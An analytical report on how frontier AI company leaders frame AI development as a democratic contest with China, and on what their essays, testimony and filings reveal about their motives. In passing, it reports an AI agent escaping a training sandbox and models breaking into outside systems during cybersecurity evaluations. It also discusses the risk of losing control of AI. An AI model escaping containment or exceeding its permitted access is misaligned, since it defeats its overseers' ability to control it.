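# Geopolitical framing by frontier AI executives: what their essays, testimony and policy submissions say about democracy, autocracy and China, and what this shows about their motives

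## What the framing claims and how words can be evidence of motive

Geopolitical framing presents AI development mainly as a contest between states or political systems. Leaders of the American companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, have used it since 2023 in essays, testimony to Congress and letters to the White House, usually with China as the rival. Their emphasis has varied considerably. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House in March as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

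A company could want the United States to stay ahead of China and also want a limit on how far anyone takes AI. Still, the emphasis has changed enough to raise the question of what such statements show about the people who make them.

### The four parts of the framing

The framing usually has four parts. The first is a race claim, that a rival is close behind and trying to overtake; Lehane wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The second is the democracy-versus-autocracy claim, that it matters greatly whether democratic or authoritarian states lead in AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman's Washington Post op-ed of July 2024 set out steps to make "democratic AI" prevail over "authoritarian AI". The third is a claim about what a Chinese lead would cause, ranging from lost sales to permanent domination. The fourth is a policy request that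 the speaker draws from the other three, such as tighter limits on chip sales, looser copyright rules, or preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject.

Each part can be true while the others are false. If Chinese developers are a few months behind, the race claim is true, but who leads may matter little, for instance if nobody can reliably control the most powerful systems. If they are ten years behind, the race claim is false, but a person can still believe that an authoritarian lead would be terrible if it ever came.

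The claim about consequences needs its own evidence. Some writers think that sole possession of very powerful AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every field of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats this as far from certain, because the leading state would also have to reduce the harm it could expect from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. The paper discusses an American lead, but the same conditions would presumably apply to China. A Chinese lead could therefore be close and unwelcome but still not decisive.

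The weakest step in these arguments is often the one from the claims to a policy request. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reviewed comments that companies and other organisations sent to the White House in early 2025 and found worry about China's progress in nearly all of them. But their requests differed. Anthropic wanted firmer action against the smuggling of advanced chips into China, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that existing controls hurt American firms without doing much to slow Chinese ones. Agreeing that there is a race does not settle that dispute, and an executive who sincerely believes in the race can still favour a policy because it helps their company.

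### The companies and the policy setting

Five companies produce most of the statements this report examines. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

The fifth company, Elon Musk's xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk announced the acquisition on February 2, 2026 (Tamsut, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, 2026), and xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Its prospectus attributed $818 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to an AI unit that contains both xAI and the social network X (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*,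 2026). The company Musk heads now both develops AI and launches satellites for the US military, so he has more than one commercial interest in the subject of AI and China.

Most of the policy requests refer to a small number of events. Export controls are US rules that limit foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department imposed the first broad set on China in October 2022 and has revised it several times. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and whose open weights let anyone download and run it. Lehane judged R1 at best on par with several American models but treated it as a sign of how close the competition had become.

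In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to submit ideas for an AI Action Plan by March 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded. The administration published the plan that July, with a title beginning "Winning the Race".

### Four motives

A leader with a geopolitical motive wants the United States, or democracies in general, to lead in AI for the sake of security or liberty, and would want this even if the company gained nothing. A commercial motive is a wish for revenue, investment, government contracts or favourable rules. A safety motive is a wish to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. A prestige motive is a wish to be first, to influence presidents and to be remembered for it. Prestige is the hardest motive to test for, because almost any prominent act serves it and so few acts can be evidence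 against it.

All of these motives can lead a person to the same words. Someone whose main concern is safety may want a large American lead because a developer that is far ahead can afford to slow down. Someone whose main concern is revenue may want the contracts that come with a national contest. One person can also hold several of these motives without being dishonest, and Altman and Brockman say this of their own company when they describe overlapping "commercial, national, and human" lenses. A 2023 brief by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the related point that AI companies' incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. The two sets of incentives may also coincide for years, during which an outsider learns very little about which motive is stronger. Outsiders can learn more from cases where the motives would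 lead to different actions.

An executive's motive for making a claim also doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Even if a chief executive warns about China only to win contracts, China may still be close behind.

### Where the words appear

How much a statement reveals depends partly on its setting. Writers have the most freedom in an op-ed. In 2024, Altman could choose his subject, timing and examples, and exaggerating a geopolitical danger in a newspaper carries almost no legal penalty. Op-ed writers also want to persuade the voters and officials among their readers, so it is fair to presume that they present the version of their beliefs most useful for persuading them.

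Testimony to Congress is different because members ask questions that the witness did not choose, and because lying can be a crime. A witness under oath who knowingly lies about a material fact commits perjury. A separate federal statute covers knowing falsehoods in congressional investigations, even without an oath, and in comments to federal agencies. In practice, these laws restrain statements of fact far more than forecasts, because a prosecutor could not easily show that a prediction about 2030 was a lie. Much of the geopolitical framing consists of predictions.

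Policy staff usually write a company's policy comments, so the comments are better evidence of the company's strategy than of its chief executive's convictions. The staff also write for one main reader, whom they have strong reason to please. Lehane's letter, for example, begins with a quotation from President Trump about America's "global dominance" and later cites Vice President Vance.

Private emails are often more candid than public statements, since the writer does not expect the public to read them. But an email to a co-founder or an investor may also be an attempt to persuade. Outsiders mostly see such messages after a lawsuit, when lawyers have picked the ones that help their side.

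Securities filings carry the heaviest legal duty. A company selling shares to the public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, and investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive. The figures on revenue and customers are therefore unusually trustworthy. The same liability leads companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, has a long section of such warnings, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the risks in Anthropic's October 2026 filing at 94 pages. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Few companies would use that phrase as advertising, but a cautious lawyer might have insisted on it even if the executives thought the danger remote, so it is weaker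 evidence of their fears than it first appears.

### Five tests

People cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when others know they have reason to misrepresent it. This is an old problem in the study of international relations, and Quek (2021) starts from it in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies it to AI companies and concludes that nobody can tell an honest company from one that says what customers and regulators like to hear if both make the same ethical commitments. The paper recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, and treats how hard they are to fake as a matter of degree. Five tests follow from this advice.

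The most important question is whether the act is costly, meaning that it loses the speaker money, access or political favour. CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A company can make a public commitment that would embarrass it if it backed down. It can spend money upfront, for example on testing facilities, or commit to ongoing costs, such as continued verification of its systems. It can also bear a cost now that it may partly recover later, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

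Apparent sacrifices need checking, because some of them also benefit the company. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. A company concerned only about its own liability might also have paused.

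Sacrifices also become weaker evidence of motive over time. Patell and Guest point out that a signal sent now may be a poor guide to how the sender will behave once it has far more power, and that the sender's aims can change. They are writing about governments, but both problems apply to companies. A sacrifice that a small laboratory made in 2023 is poor evidence about the same firm once its revenue is many times larger and some of its leaders have left.

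Another test is whether the company already sought the policy before it began to justify it by competition with China. If so, the geopolitical argument probably did not produce the request, although a sincere person can find a new reason for an old opinion. Lehane states that OpenAI's March 2025 proposals derive from or update its Economic Blueprint, a policy document from earlier that year. That interval is too short to show much, so a proper check has to go back to the first time the company made each request.

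The same test applies to safety. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) lists among OpenAI's ideas an agreed limit on how fast models' capabilities grow and an agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. The 2026 call for limits therefore has a precedent that predates the company's warnings about the Communist Party, which makes it harder to dismiss as something invented that November.

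Comparing what a leader tells different audiences can also provide evidence of motive. Everyone changes emphasis to suit the audience, and a letter to the White House will naturally dwell on national strength. A contradiction is stronger evidence, such as a leader describing China as months behind when asking for subsidies and as years behind when reassuring investors.

The timing of changes in an executive's message can also be evidence of motive. If executives sincerely believe the US is in a race with China, their warnings should grow more urgent when a strong Chinese model appears and less urgent when the American lead grows. A message that shifts with elections, lawsuits or funding rounds, while the technical evidence stays the same, looks more like strategy. Early 2025 is hard to use for this test because DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, the day of Trump's second inauguration, so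 a change of tone that spring could reflect either sincere concern or strategy.

The remaining test is whether leaders act on what they say. A leader who says that authoritarian governments must not control advanced AI should be reluctant to take their money or sell to them, and one who says that the risks call for caution should sometimes delay a product. This test, too, can count in the speaker's favour, because giving up sales for a stated view is some evidence that a company believes it.

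### How far a statement should move an opinion

A hypothetical example shows why the tests put so much weight on costly acts. Suppose that a leader is either sincere about the geopolitical danger or purely commercial, and that an observer starts with a prior, a probability before any evidence, of 50% for each. This leaves out mixed motives for the sake of simple arithmetic. Suppose also that sincere leaders would use the framing 90% of the time and purely commercial ones 80% of the time. After hearing it, the observer should put the probability of sincerity at

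(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The speech barely changes the probability, because both kinds of leader would probably have given it. Now suppose that the leader does something that a sincere person would do 50% of the time and a purely commercial one only 10% of the time. The probability that the leader is sincere becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 83%. The act is much stronger evidence than the speech, even though half of all sincere leaders would not do it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 5 for the act and 1.125 for the speech. It would take about fourteen speeches to equal the one act, and only if they were independent of one another, which repeated speeches by one person are not.

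Avoiding the framing is also evidence. If the leader avoids it, the probability of sincerity falls from 50% to about 33%, a much larger change than the increase from using it. If the leader could perform the costly act but declines, the probability falls to about 36%.

The figures are invented, and in real cases people disagree about them. The number most open to dispute is the chance that a purely commercial leader would have done the same thing. An admirer of the company may put it at 10%. A critic who believes the sacrifice won goodwill with regulators or helped to recruit staff may put it at 40%, and the act would then raise the probability of sincerity only to about 56%.

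## Essays by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued the geopolitical case under their own names, Altman mainly in one newspaper op-ed and Amodei in a series of long essays on his website and a co-written op-ed. These texts are weak evidence of motive, but they contain the whole argument, including premises usually missing from speeches and letters to the White House. Readers can therefore check whether the conclusions follow and who would gain if governments acted on them.

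### Altman's two futures

Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, which the Washington Post published on July 25, 2024, asks readers to choose between two worlds. As a set of premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Either the United States and its allies will lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will lead and use it to entrench and extend their power.
2. "There is no third option."
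3. The American-led world would be far better.
4. The United States is ahead, but authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it.
5. The United States should therefore act now to keep its lead.

Altman supports the fourth premise by citing Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever wins in AI will rule the world, and China's aim, stated the same year, of leading the field by 2030. These are good evidence of ambition but little evidence of how close either country was to leading in 2024.

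The second premise is the weakest. Each of Altman's futures combines a claim about who leads with a claim about what the leader does, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. The United States could lead and keep the best systems for itself. An elected government could use them against its own citizens. China and the United States could stay roughly level for decades, or both could lose control of what they build. Governments could also agree on limits, as OpenAI itself had suggested fourteen months earlier. Altman may have meant something narrower, that if the United States declines to set the terms for AI, an authoritarian state will. That is easier to defend, but it's a forecast that he would need evidence for.

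Altman drew four requests from the argument, several of which Lockwood quotes in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He wanted companies and the government to develop security measures that protect the coalition's lead, and public-private partnerships to build infrastructure that gives American firms more computing power. He asked the government to adopt a "coherent commercial diplomacy policy for AI", with clear rules on dealings abroad. He also called for global norms, and suggested an international body loosely modelled on the organisation that manages internet domain names.

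The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* describes the package as a call for an American-led global alliance. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes the requests as more detailed than his earlier ones, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Someone who accepted all five premises could reasonably want these policies, but so could someone who rejected them and ran a company short of computing power, because the infrastructure request would be just as useful to OpenAI if China had no AI industry.

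### The 2026 restatement and the dispute over chips

Altman was making much the same case two years later. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, from July 2026, reports that he asked for more data centres, the electricity to run them, clearer rules on foreign investment, and an effort to reach allied countries before an authoritarian supplier does. He argues that technology carries values, so exporting a democratic version is itself a security measure. He has also told lawmakers that the state should pay for safety testing but should not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

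OpenAI had by then acted consistently with the argument by releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. These were its first open-weight models in years, and developers in allied countries can run them on their own machines. Its position on open weights in July 2026 is less clear. The Next Web says OpenAI was absent from an industry letter supporting American open models, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published on August 2, names it among the companies that Nvidia's chief executive rallied to sign such a letter. The reports may differ because OpenAI signed late.

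Altman differs most clearly from Amodei on export controls. Altman's commercial diplomacy combines controls with active sales of American AI to friendly states. Amodei wants tighter controls, and after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 he wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China. Altman moved further from this position in an October 2026 interview with Politico. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he wants the United States to lead but disagrees with chip controls designed to benefit only Americans. He added that model weights can travel over a network, so blocking hardware can't solve the long-term geopolitical problem.

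A government that stole a model's weights would still need a great many chips to run millions of copies of it, which is the use Amodei fears most. Export controls could therefore limit what a rival does with a stolen model even if they failed to stop the theft.

In the same interview, Altman claimed that OpenAI's best unreleased models are far stronger than any Chinese company's best. This makes the race claim less urgent, but it doesn't contradict his 2024 warning that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed", since a large lead can still be temporary.

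In 2024 Altman used the language of freedom against authoritarian states. In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, he also used it against the heavier regulation Amodei favours, which he said would trade liberty for safety. By October, in Huxiu's account, he was saying that AI could go wrong either through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety, and that it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. He may well believe this, but the argument also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, because Anthropic is a San Francisco laboratory and OpenAI's closest competitor.

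### Amodei's argument, step by step

Amodei built up his argument over twenty months. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the good that AI could do, includes a few paragraphs on international conflict. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it can help either side and because better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. Democracies would have to make sure that it does, and his "current guess" at how is what he calls an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer AI's benefits to a growing circle of countries that support the strategy (the "carrot").

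If this worked, the coalition's opponents would be isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

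Amodei made the case again in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed published on January 6, two weeks before the inauguration. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering and could carry out tasks such as designing new weapons. They wrote that the incoming administration had a chance to secure "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". The op-ed emphasizes America more than the October essay does, as one would expect given its intended reader, but it makes the same demand for export controls. The op-ed appeared two weeks before DeepSeek's R1 and the October essay three months before it, so Amodei was not reacting to DeepSeek when he first called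 for denying China chips.

Amodei made the full argument in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, describes the risks of AI at length, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, makes policy requests based on them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the January essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

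Amodei's whole argument depends on AI becoming what he calls "powerful AI", a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He also calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks there is a decent chance of it within one or two years of January 2026 and a very strong chance within a few.

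From this he infers that AI will become the main source of military and economic power. In June, Amodei gave the example of a state with 100 million such geniuses, which could assign ten million each to strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. A state without powerful AI, or one three years behind, could then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

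Roughly five centuries separate the Marines from the swordsmen, so the comparison equates a year of AI progress with well over a hundred years of ordinary military progress. That is possible only if ideas turn into weapons very quickly. A new drone design still needs factories, materials, energy and tests, and Amodei acknowledges in his own definition of powerful AI that the response time of the physical world may limit it. The comparison also leaves out nuclear deterrence, since the swordsmen had no nuclear weapons. In January Amodei answered that objection by arguing that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, or that a state might win through surveillance and propaganda without giving its victim an obvious moment to retaliate. He grants that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. This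 is a reasonable argument for caution, but it's much weaker than the comparison suggests.

Amodei treats permanent repression as a separate danger. Today's autocrats need soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI would remove that need. He imagines a system that reads all of a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, armed drones that follow each citizen, and personal AI agents that influence people's opinions over years. A population without powerful AI could not overthrow a state that had it. He adds that this could happen even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, because each could still crush its own people.

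If repression can become permanent inside a country that conquers nobody, an American lead doesn't prevent it, because China could build the apparatus at home while behind in AI. So Amodei needs the coalition to do more than stay ahead. He writes that with predominance in AI it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. That means pressuring a nuclear-armed state over how it governs its own people, which would give a Chinese official who read the passage a reason to speed up AI development.

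Amodei's case for denying chips to China follows from his belief that powerful AI is close. He calls chips and the tools that make them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He argues that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that those are probably the years that matter. Many people in Washington favour selling chips to China because they think sales would make it depend on American technology. Amodei replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales only help it in the meantime. He says he would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further away.

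Amodei described the final steps, sharing benefits and expanding the coalition, more fully in June. Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny both to adversaries, agree on common safety tests, help developing countries benefit, and defend one another against attacks that use AI. They would have to renounce AI-driven repression at home. Democracies would join first, then other countries that met the standards, and ideally the whole world. He wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside to grow steadily.

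### Abuse by democracies and by AI companies

Unlike Altman in 2024, Amodei also warns about his own side. In January he ranked the actors most likely to seize power with AI, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials who may refuse an unlawful order. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around this protection, and Amodei observes that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

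He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case because Ukraine or Taiwan might need them. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In June he proposed banning their use inside the United States and ending the government's bulk purchases of personal data. He also wrote that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies.

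These passages are some evidence of sincerity. A writer who wanted only to please the government would be unlikely to rank democracies second on a list of threats, and the warning about AI companies covers Anthropic. But general warnings are easy to make. The Decoder reports that critics of the January essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company whose software helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

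### Who the rival is and what may go abroad

Altman's op-ed names Russia and China as examples of a general authoritarian threat. Amodei chooses by capability, and puts China first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He says most other undemocratic countries have no company that builds frontier models. In a statement on open weights that Anthropic published in July 2026, he described the rival as authoritarian governments, "not solely" the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei's choice fits his argument better than Altman's does. Putin's remark is vivid, but Russia is an odd example if the danger comes from whoever builds the strongest AI.

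They also disagree about why a lead matters. Altman's op-ed is mostly about whose values AI will carry and who will share in its benefits, which would still matter if AI turned out to be an important but ordinary technology, like the internet. Amodei's case depends on AI being more powerful than that. He rejects the comparison with the internet and telecommunications and says that AI resets "the whole game board". If progress stalled well short of a country of geniuses, most of his reasons for denying chips to China would lose their force, while Altman's reasons for selling American AI abroad would be about as good as before.

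Both leaders would sell AI services to friendly countries, and Amodei would let members of the coalition buy chips freely. They disagree about sales to China and about whether spreading American technology is a strategy at all. Amodei says that arguing chip sales help America win is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

### Which requests help the author's company

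Most of Altman's requests would help OpenAI directly. Infrastructure partnerships would supply the computing power it needs, better security would protect its models from theft, and commercial diplomacy would open foreign markets. The Next Web observes that the friendly states in his plan largely match OpenAI's potential customers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so a policy of spreading American AI suits the company unusually well.

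Amodei's requests help Anthropic less obviously. Denying chips to China slows Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic loses no sales because it doesn't sell chips. As a large buyer of chips, Anthropic also gains a little when Chinese firms can't bid for them, but so does OpenAI, whose chief executive is more sceptical of export controls. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The crackdown would protect Anthropic's products from imitation.

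Amodei's most disputed request is for mandatory testing. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that Amodei's strategy is "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2026). He claims that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors.

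The charge has some merit, because a fixed compliance cost burdens a rich company less. But the threshold would exempt developers of small models. Two of the state laws that Anthropic supported, in California and New York, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The government could also use the proposed power against Anthropic's own models, which are among the most capable and therefore among the most likely to fail. The rule would most burden other large developers and anyone who releases very capable open weights, since they cannot withdraw them later.

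Amodei has also declined to support a policy that would have suited his company. In July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, he wrote in the Anthropic statement that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition and do nothing about his main worries. A leader with purely commercial motives might have supported the ban or kept quiet. But this is weaker evidence of his motives than it looks, because people had already accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business, and denying this was good for its reputation.

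His opposition to chip sales carried more political risk, because he was publicly attacking the policy of a government that buys from his company and regulates it. In January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei called the plan "crazy" in an interview at Davos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The risk was real, but by Amodei's own account it had not hurt the company by then, which is the best reason to discount it. In the January essay he says that many people warned him that open disagreement could bring unfavourable treatment, and then that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke out.

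### From a dangerous Chinese lead to building quickly

Altman asks for more computing power for American firms, and Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but neither writes that his own company should build as fast as it can because a Chinese lead is dangerous. A reader can easily infer this, and the companies do build quickly, so the inference is worth testing, though it needs at least three further premises.

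Competition with China justifies a company's speed only if that speed adds to the American lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work near the frontier, and if one of them slowed down, the others would keep most of the American advantage. Amodei agrees when he argues that stopping is futile because if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". By the same reasoning, a single company's haste adds little to the country's position. A company therefore has to justify its own speed on grounds unrelated to China, for instance by arguing that the most careful developer should lead and that it is more careful than its competitors, which may be true of one of them.

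Keeping a US lead also depends on American advances not spreading to China. In the July statement, Anthropic says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier, though not level with it. If so, faster progress at US labs also speeds up progress in China. Axios reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that summer with open weights, reached frontier-level performance.

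Finally, the argument for building AI quickly requires speed to be better than the alternatives. A country can also widen its lead by slowing the other side, and Amodei believes that denying China chips does this simply and effectively. If he's right, the democracies can keep their lead without any company hurrying, so his strongest policy request weakens the case for building quickly. This objection doesn't apply to Altman's version, which puts less weight on denial and so depends more on American firms continuing to expand.

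The danger of a Chinese lead supports national policies much better than it supports any one company's schedule. A company may still have good commercial or scientific reasons to build quickly.

### Tegmark's objection and the best reply to it

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy in the same month that Amodei proposed it. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides suffer enormous losses if either finishes. Tegmark considers the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people, a suicide race because researchers are closer to building such systems than to controlling them. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and that both will cut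 corners on safety and lose control to the machines.

Tegmark proposes instead that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each government would set binding safety standards out of self-interest, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI developers would have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety before proceeding, much as the operator of a nuclear reactor has to show that the yearly chance of a meltdown is tiny. Once the United States and China had each adopted such rules, they would have reason to press everyone else to do the same.

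Tegmark and Amodei agree that advanced AI could escape human control but disagree about how likely that is. In January Amodei called misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers didn't intend, a real risk with a measurable probability, but denied that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* said the main disagreement was over whether loss of control is a greater danger than nearly permanent authoritarianism, and guessed that Amodei puts the probability of loss of control at 5–25% and that of such authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes.

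Even if those guesses are right, the two totals don't settle the matter, because what counts is how much racing changes each of them. Racing is better than going slowly only if

(a_slow − a_race) × A > (c_race − c_slow) × C,

where a is the probability of lasting authoritarian domination, c is the probability of losing control, and A and C measure how bad each would be. Suppose that the two are equally bad and that racing cuts the authoritarian risk from 30% to 15%. If it raises the risk of losing control from 10% to 15%, racing is the better choice. If it raises that risk from 10% to 30%, racing is worse, although it still halves the danger from autocracy. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who fear the same things can reach opposite policies.

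Amodei's best reply to Tegmark is in the last part of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that taking time to build AI safely conflicts with staying ahead of authoritarian states, but argues that stopping, or even slowing substantially, is untenable. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He argues that denying them chips could gain time without an agreement. If this delayed them by a few years, the democracies could use the time to build more carefully and still finish first. He made a related point when Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked how export controls fitted with his old worries about racing. Amodei answered that if the US and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing and nothing would hold either back.

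This changes the entente strategy considerably. In 2024 Amodei wanted to gain a lead partly by "scaling quickly", the phrase Tegmark singled out. By 2026 he saw the lead as a way to go somewhat slower.

Tegmark could answer that a true suicide race needs no enforcement, since a government that understood the danger would hold back out of self-interest. That depends on whether Beijing believes the danger is real. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, asked how Amodei could find evidence that would cause China to stop. Some relevant evidence emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed, according to Axios, that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. That July, Amodei conceded part of Tegmark's point. He wrote in the Anthropic statement that safety testing would have to be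 global to work, and that China might join because it too has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

It is unclear how long the buffer would be and whether anyone would use it. Amodei doesn't think that denying China chips can gain more than a few years, and if distillation keeps Chinese models within months of the frontier, the democracies may have only months. American companies also race one another. Amodei says a common legal framework would have to govern that race, though policymakers had largely rejected even his modest proposals. His June plan would let the government block a dangerous model's release, but it doesn't limit how fast companies develop the next one. Without such a limit, each company has a reason to use the extra time to get ahead of its American rivals.

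## Public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk compete with the same Chinese developers as Altman and Amodei, and by 2026 all three described China as close behind or likely to pull ahead. They disagree about why that matters and what governments should do. Because they face the same competition, their disagreements are some evidence of what else shapes each leader's position.

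### Google's dropped pledge

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, introduced the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They describe a global competition for AI leadership and write that "democracies should lead in AI development". They want companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They say Google is updating its principles "with that backdrop".

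The post commits Google in general terms to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assessing whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It does not mention weapons, surveillance or the list that Google was dropping. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether Google was keeping the old pledge, but the new commitment depends mostly on Google's own judgement.

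The democracy-versus-autocracy claim gives some support to ending the ban on weapons work. If democracies should lead, and their armed forces need good AI to defend them, a company that refuses all such work is withholding something useful. But the claim does little to justify dropping the pledge on surveillance, because the pledge excluded only surveillance that broke international norms, which countries committed to human rights shouldn't want.

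The change also suited Google commercially, because it sells cloud computing and AI to governments and the old list limited what it could offer a defence ministry. In 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models. The post is weak evidence of Hassabis's own convictions, because it is a company statement with two authors and because he signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

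### Hassabis on cooperation

Hassabis stresses cooperation much more when he speaks for himself. Days after the post, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that countries seemed to be cooperating less, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He repeated the point that June, according to ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*. He has also suggested an international research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In January 2026 he said that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would not help unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards.

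Hassabis told CNBC the same month that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind", closer than they had seemed a year or two earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he attributed the lack of Chinese scientific breakthroughs to mindset more than to talent or hardware.

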